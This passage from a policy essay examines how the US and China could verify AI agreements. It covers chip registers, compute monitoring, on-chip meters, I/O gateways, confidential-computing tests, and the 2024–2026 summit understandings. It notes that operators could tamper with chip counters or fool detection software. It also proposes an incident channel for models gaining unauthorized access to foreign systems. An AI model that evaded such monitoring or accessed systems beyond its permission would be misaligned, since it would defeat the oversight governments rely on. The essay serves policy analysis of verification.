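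Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners, but the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. If 1% of the 4.5 million untraced chips were in secret sites, those sites would hold 45,000 chips, more than four times the number in the smallest site that can be reliably found by satellite. But Epoch was searching public sources for large facilities, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should be able to trace more.

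A chip register would be especially awkward for Beijing because an accurate one would show American officials where smuggling and foreign rentals had defeated their export controls. China might therefore refuse to provide one even if it planned to keep its promise on safety. Washington could make a register more acceptable by agreeing not to use it to enforce export controls, but that would weaken the controls that help preserve its lead.

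### Measuring a training run

Rules based on training compute currently depend on developers' own figures. Ansari reports that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to verify those figures. He rates 20 possible verification mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

Cloud companies already keep records that can help with verification. Because they bill for the service, they know which chips a customer uses, for how long and how much power the chips draw. These records don't cover a developer that owns its data centres. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it.

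Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose the software monitors 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. If it misclassifies 5% of each kind, it catches nine or ten of the runs but also flags about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. Inspectors would have to investigate every alarm before a government accused its rival of cheating.

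A meter inside each chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and a determined operator could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

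Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes one design, a gateway that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Such a device could be part of a system that works in four steps.

1. During training, the device produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the content but would not match if anyone later changed the data.
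2. The developer then sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check the data against the codes.
4. They run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable bypassed the device. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works at the scale of a frontier developer. Baker and colleagues warn that, without much more research, states could probably get around both on-chip and external devices.

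Some of this technology may be unnecessary if states admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for immature tools. But inspectors may remember sensitive details, so a government that fears espionage may prefer to wait for equipment that can't retain them.

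Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. They are more optimistic about politics, because the five years don't include the time governments take to decide to fund the work.

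### Tests and algorithms

One state can check another's safety tests without seeing everything the developer knows. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without seeing one another's data. The method relies on "confidential computing", a security feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but doubts it could protect state secrets against a determined effort by the United States or China.

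The state that writes the test also has reasons to keep it secret. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. Baker and colleagues add that a verified score shows only how a model did on the test, so someone still has to establish that the test measures the danger.

Open-weight models make one part of verification easier. American and British institutes already test Chinese open-weight models without asking Beijing, whereas Chinese officials can't examine closed American models in the same way. The United States could therefore check a Chinese promise about test results better than China could check an American one, at least for models whose weights are published.

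Algorithms are the hardest thing to check because an idea needs no building and uses no power. A better algorithm can also make the other checks less useful. Suppose that every year new methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. After three years, a developer could use 1,250 chips to do what now takes 10,000, and the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing power to fail before the other parts of a verification system do.

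Checks on algorithms would have to rely mainly on people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring would expose a company's most valuable research and invite abuse by governments. Lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improve would be more practical, but each reduction would bring smaller sites under the agreement and make cheating harder to detect.

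### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the dialogue did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

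In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society called the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by the time of its analysis.

AI talks returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had by then held no official AI talks for two years, which Xiao called remarkable given the speed of AI development (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

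The two governments' texts from the September summit in Washington are almost identical in the passages ChinaTechNews prints. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026" and called it AI.

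Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, a government that does not report a break-in can say it was too minor.

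Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, went further in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

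Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026).

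During the same trip, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That declaration repeated an established formula, whereas a text on military AI would have needed new wording. But without such a text, it is impossible to tell whether Beijing accepted Bessent's words.

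### How binding the understandings are

The five questions used earlier to judge company promises also apply to these understandings. The table answers the first three.

| Understanding | Who stated it | How exact it is | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments, in writing | A clear principle, with no definition of control | Very little, because nuclear command systems are secret |
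| Holding a dialogue, May 2026 | The Chinese foreign ministry | A promise to talk | Whether officials meet |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, in separate texts | A date for the next exchange, but no definition of an incident | Whether meetings happen and notices arrive |
| Sharing testing practice, November 2026 | Bessent, in a speech | An expectation, with no list of what to share | Whether documents arrive, but not whether they are complete |
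| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Unclear which decisions it covers | Very little |

None of the five understandings includes a penalty, and either government can abandon any of them, as the end of the Geneva channel showed. None puts a legal duty on an AI developer. By the definition used for companies, all five are voluntary commitments at most, and in his remark about testing, Bessent only predicted one.

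The Shenzhen understanding is especially hard to interpret. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the broader version, but the narrower one might allow it if a human had ordered the operation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions.

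Human control of weapons is also among the hardest things to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. The two governments' most substantive statements therefore concern promises that neither can check. The statements may still matter inside each country, where officers and officials can cite them to argue against delegating a decision to a machine.

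### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

None of these understandings obliges either country to slow AI development. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate regulation for safety. According to Frudd, Trump ruled out regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

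Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In May, he had said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

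The administration also objects to international control itself. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Verification would probably require a shared institution, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, so this objection would make even an agreement that benefits both countries harder to check.

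China's stated priority is to develop AI while keeping it under human control. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews, but he did not propose a slowdown. Baker and colleagues report that Beijing had earlier retreated from stricter safety proposals during a discussion in which failing to develop was called the greatest threat to security. China also has a reason to hesitate that the United States lacks, because it would stay behind if both countries slowed equally.

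Each government has suspected that calls for restraint help the other. Before the September summit, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. The two claims can't both be right about the same slowdown, but each government could sincerely believe its own because neither can yet verify that the other would slow down too.

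### Commitments that could come first

The incident channel is the easiest place to start because the two governments would only have to define an incident. Each could agree to notify the other within 72 hours whenever a model from one of its developers gains unauthorized access to a computer system in the other country. The victim would often have its own evidence of the intrusion, so a failure to report it would be noticeable.

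Each government could also declare every AI data centre above 10 megawatts, with its location and power supply. The other could check the list against satellite images without entering a building. The list would reveal little that isn't already visible by satellite, and the discovery of an undeclared site would be a clear warning. The list would not show what the computers were doing, but later chip counts would depend on it.

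On testing, the two countries could begin with an open-weight model that anyone can download. Experts on each side would run the same tests for dangerous hacking skills and compare the results, without exposing any private weights. If the results agreed, the governments could promise to run those tests on their own developers' models before release. This would be a new commitment for both, since China's existing assessments deal mostly with content and federal testing in the United States is voluntary.

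These steps would only slightly weaken the premise that rivals will not accept similar rules. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China would keep an agreement to limit training, and that a China that would keep it is 95% likely to send incident notices properly. A China that would break it is still 60% likely to send them properly, because doing so requires little sacrifice. If China sends the notices properly, the official's estimate should rise to about 28%. If China instead kept a commitment so demanding that an unreliable China would have only a 20% chance of keeping it, the estimate would rise to about 54%.

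If Beijing refused to declare data centres that satellites can already see, that would also be informative, because officials who doubt it would accept stricter rules would have better evidence for their view. The same test applies to Washington, since Chinese officials are just as unsure whether it would accept a joint rule.
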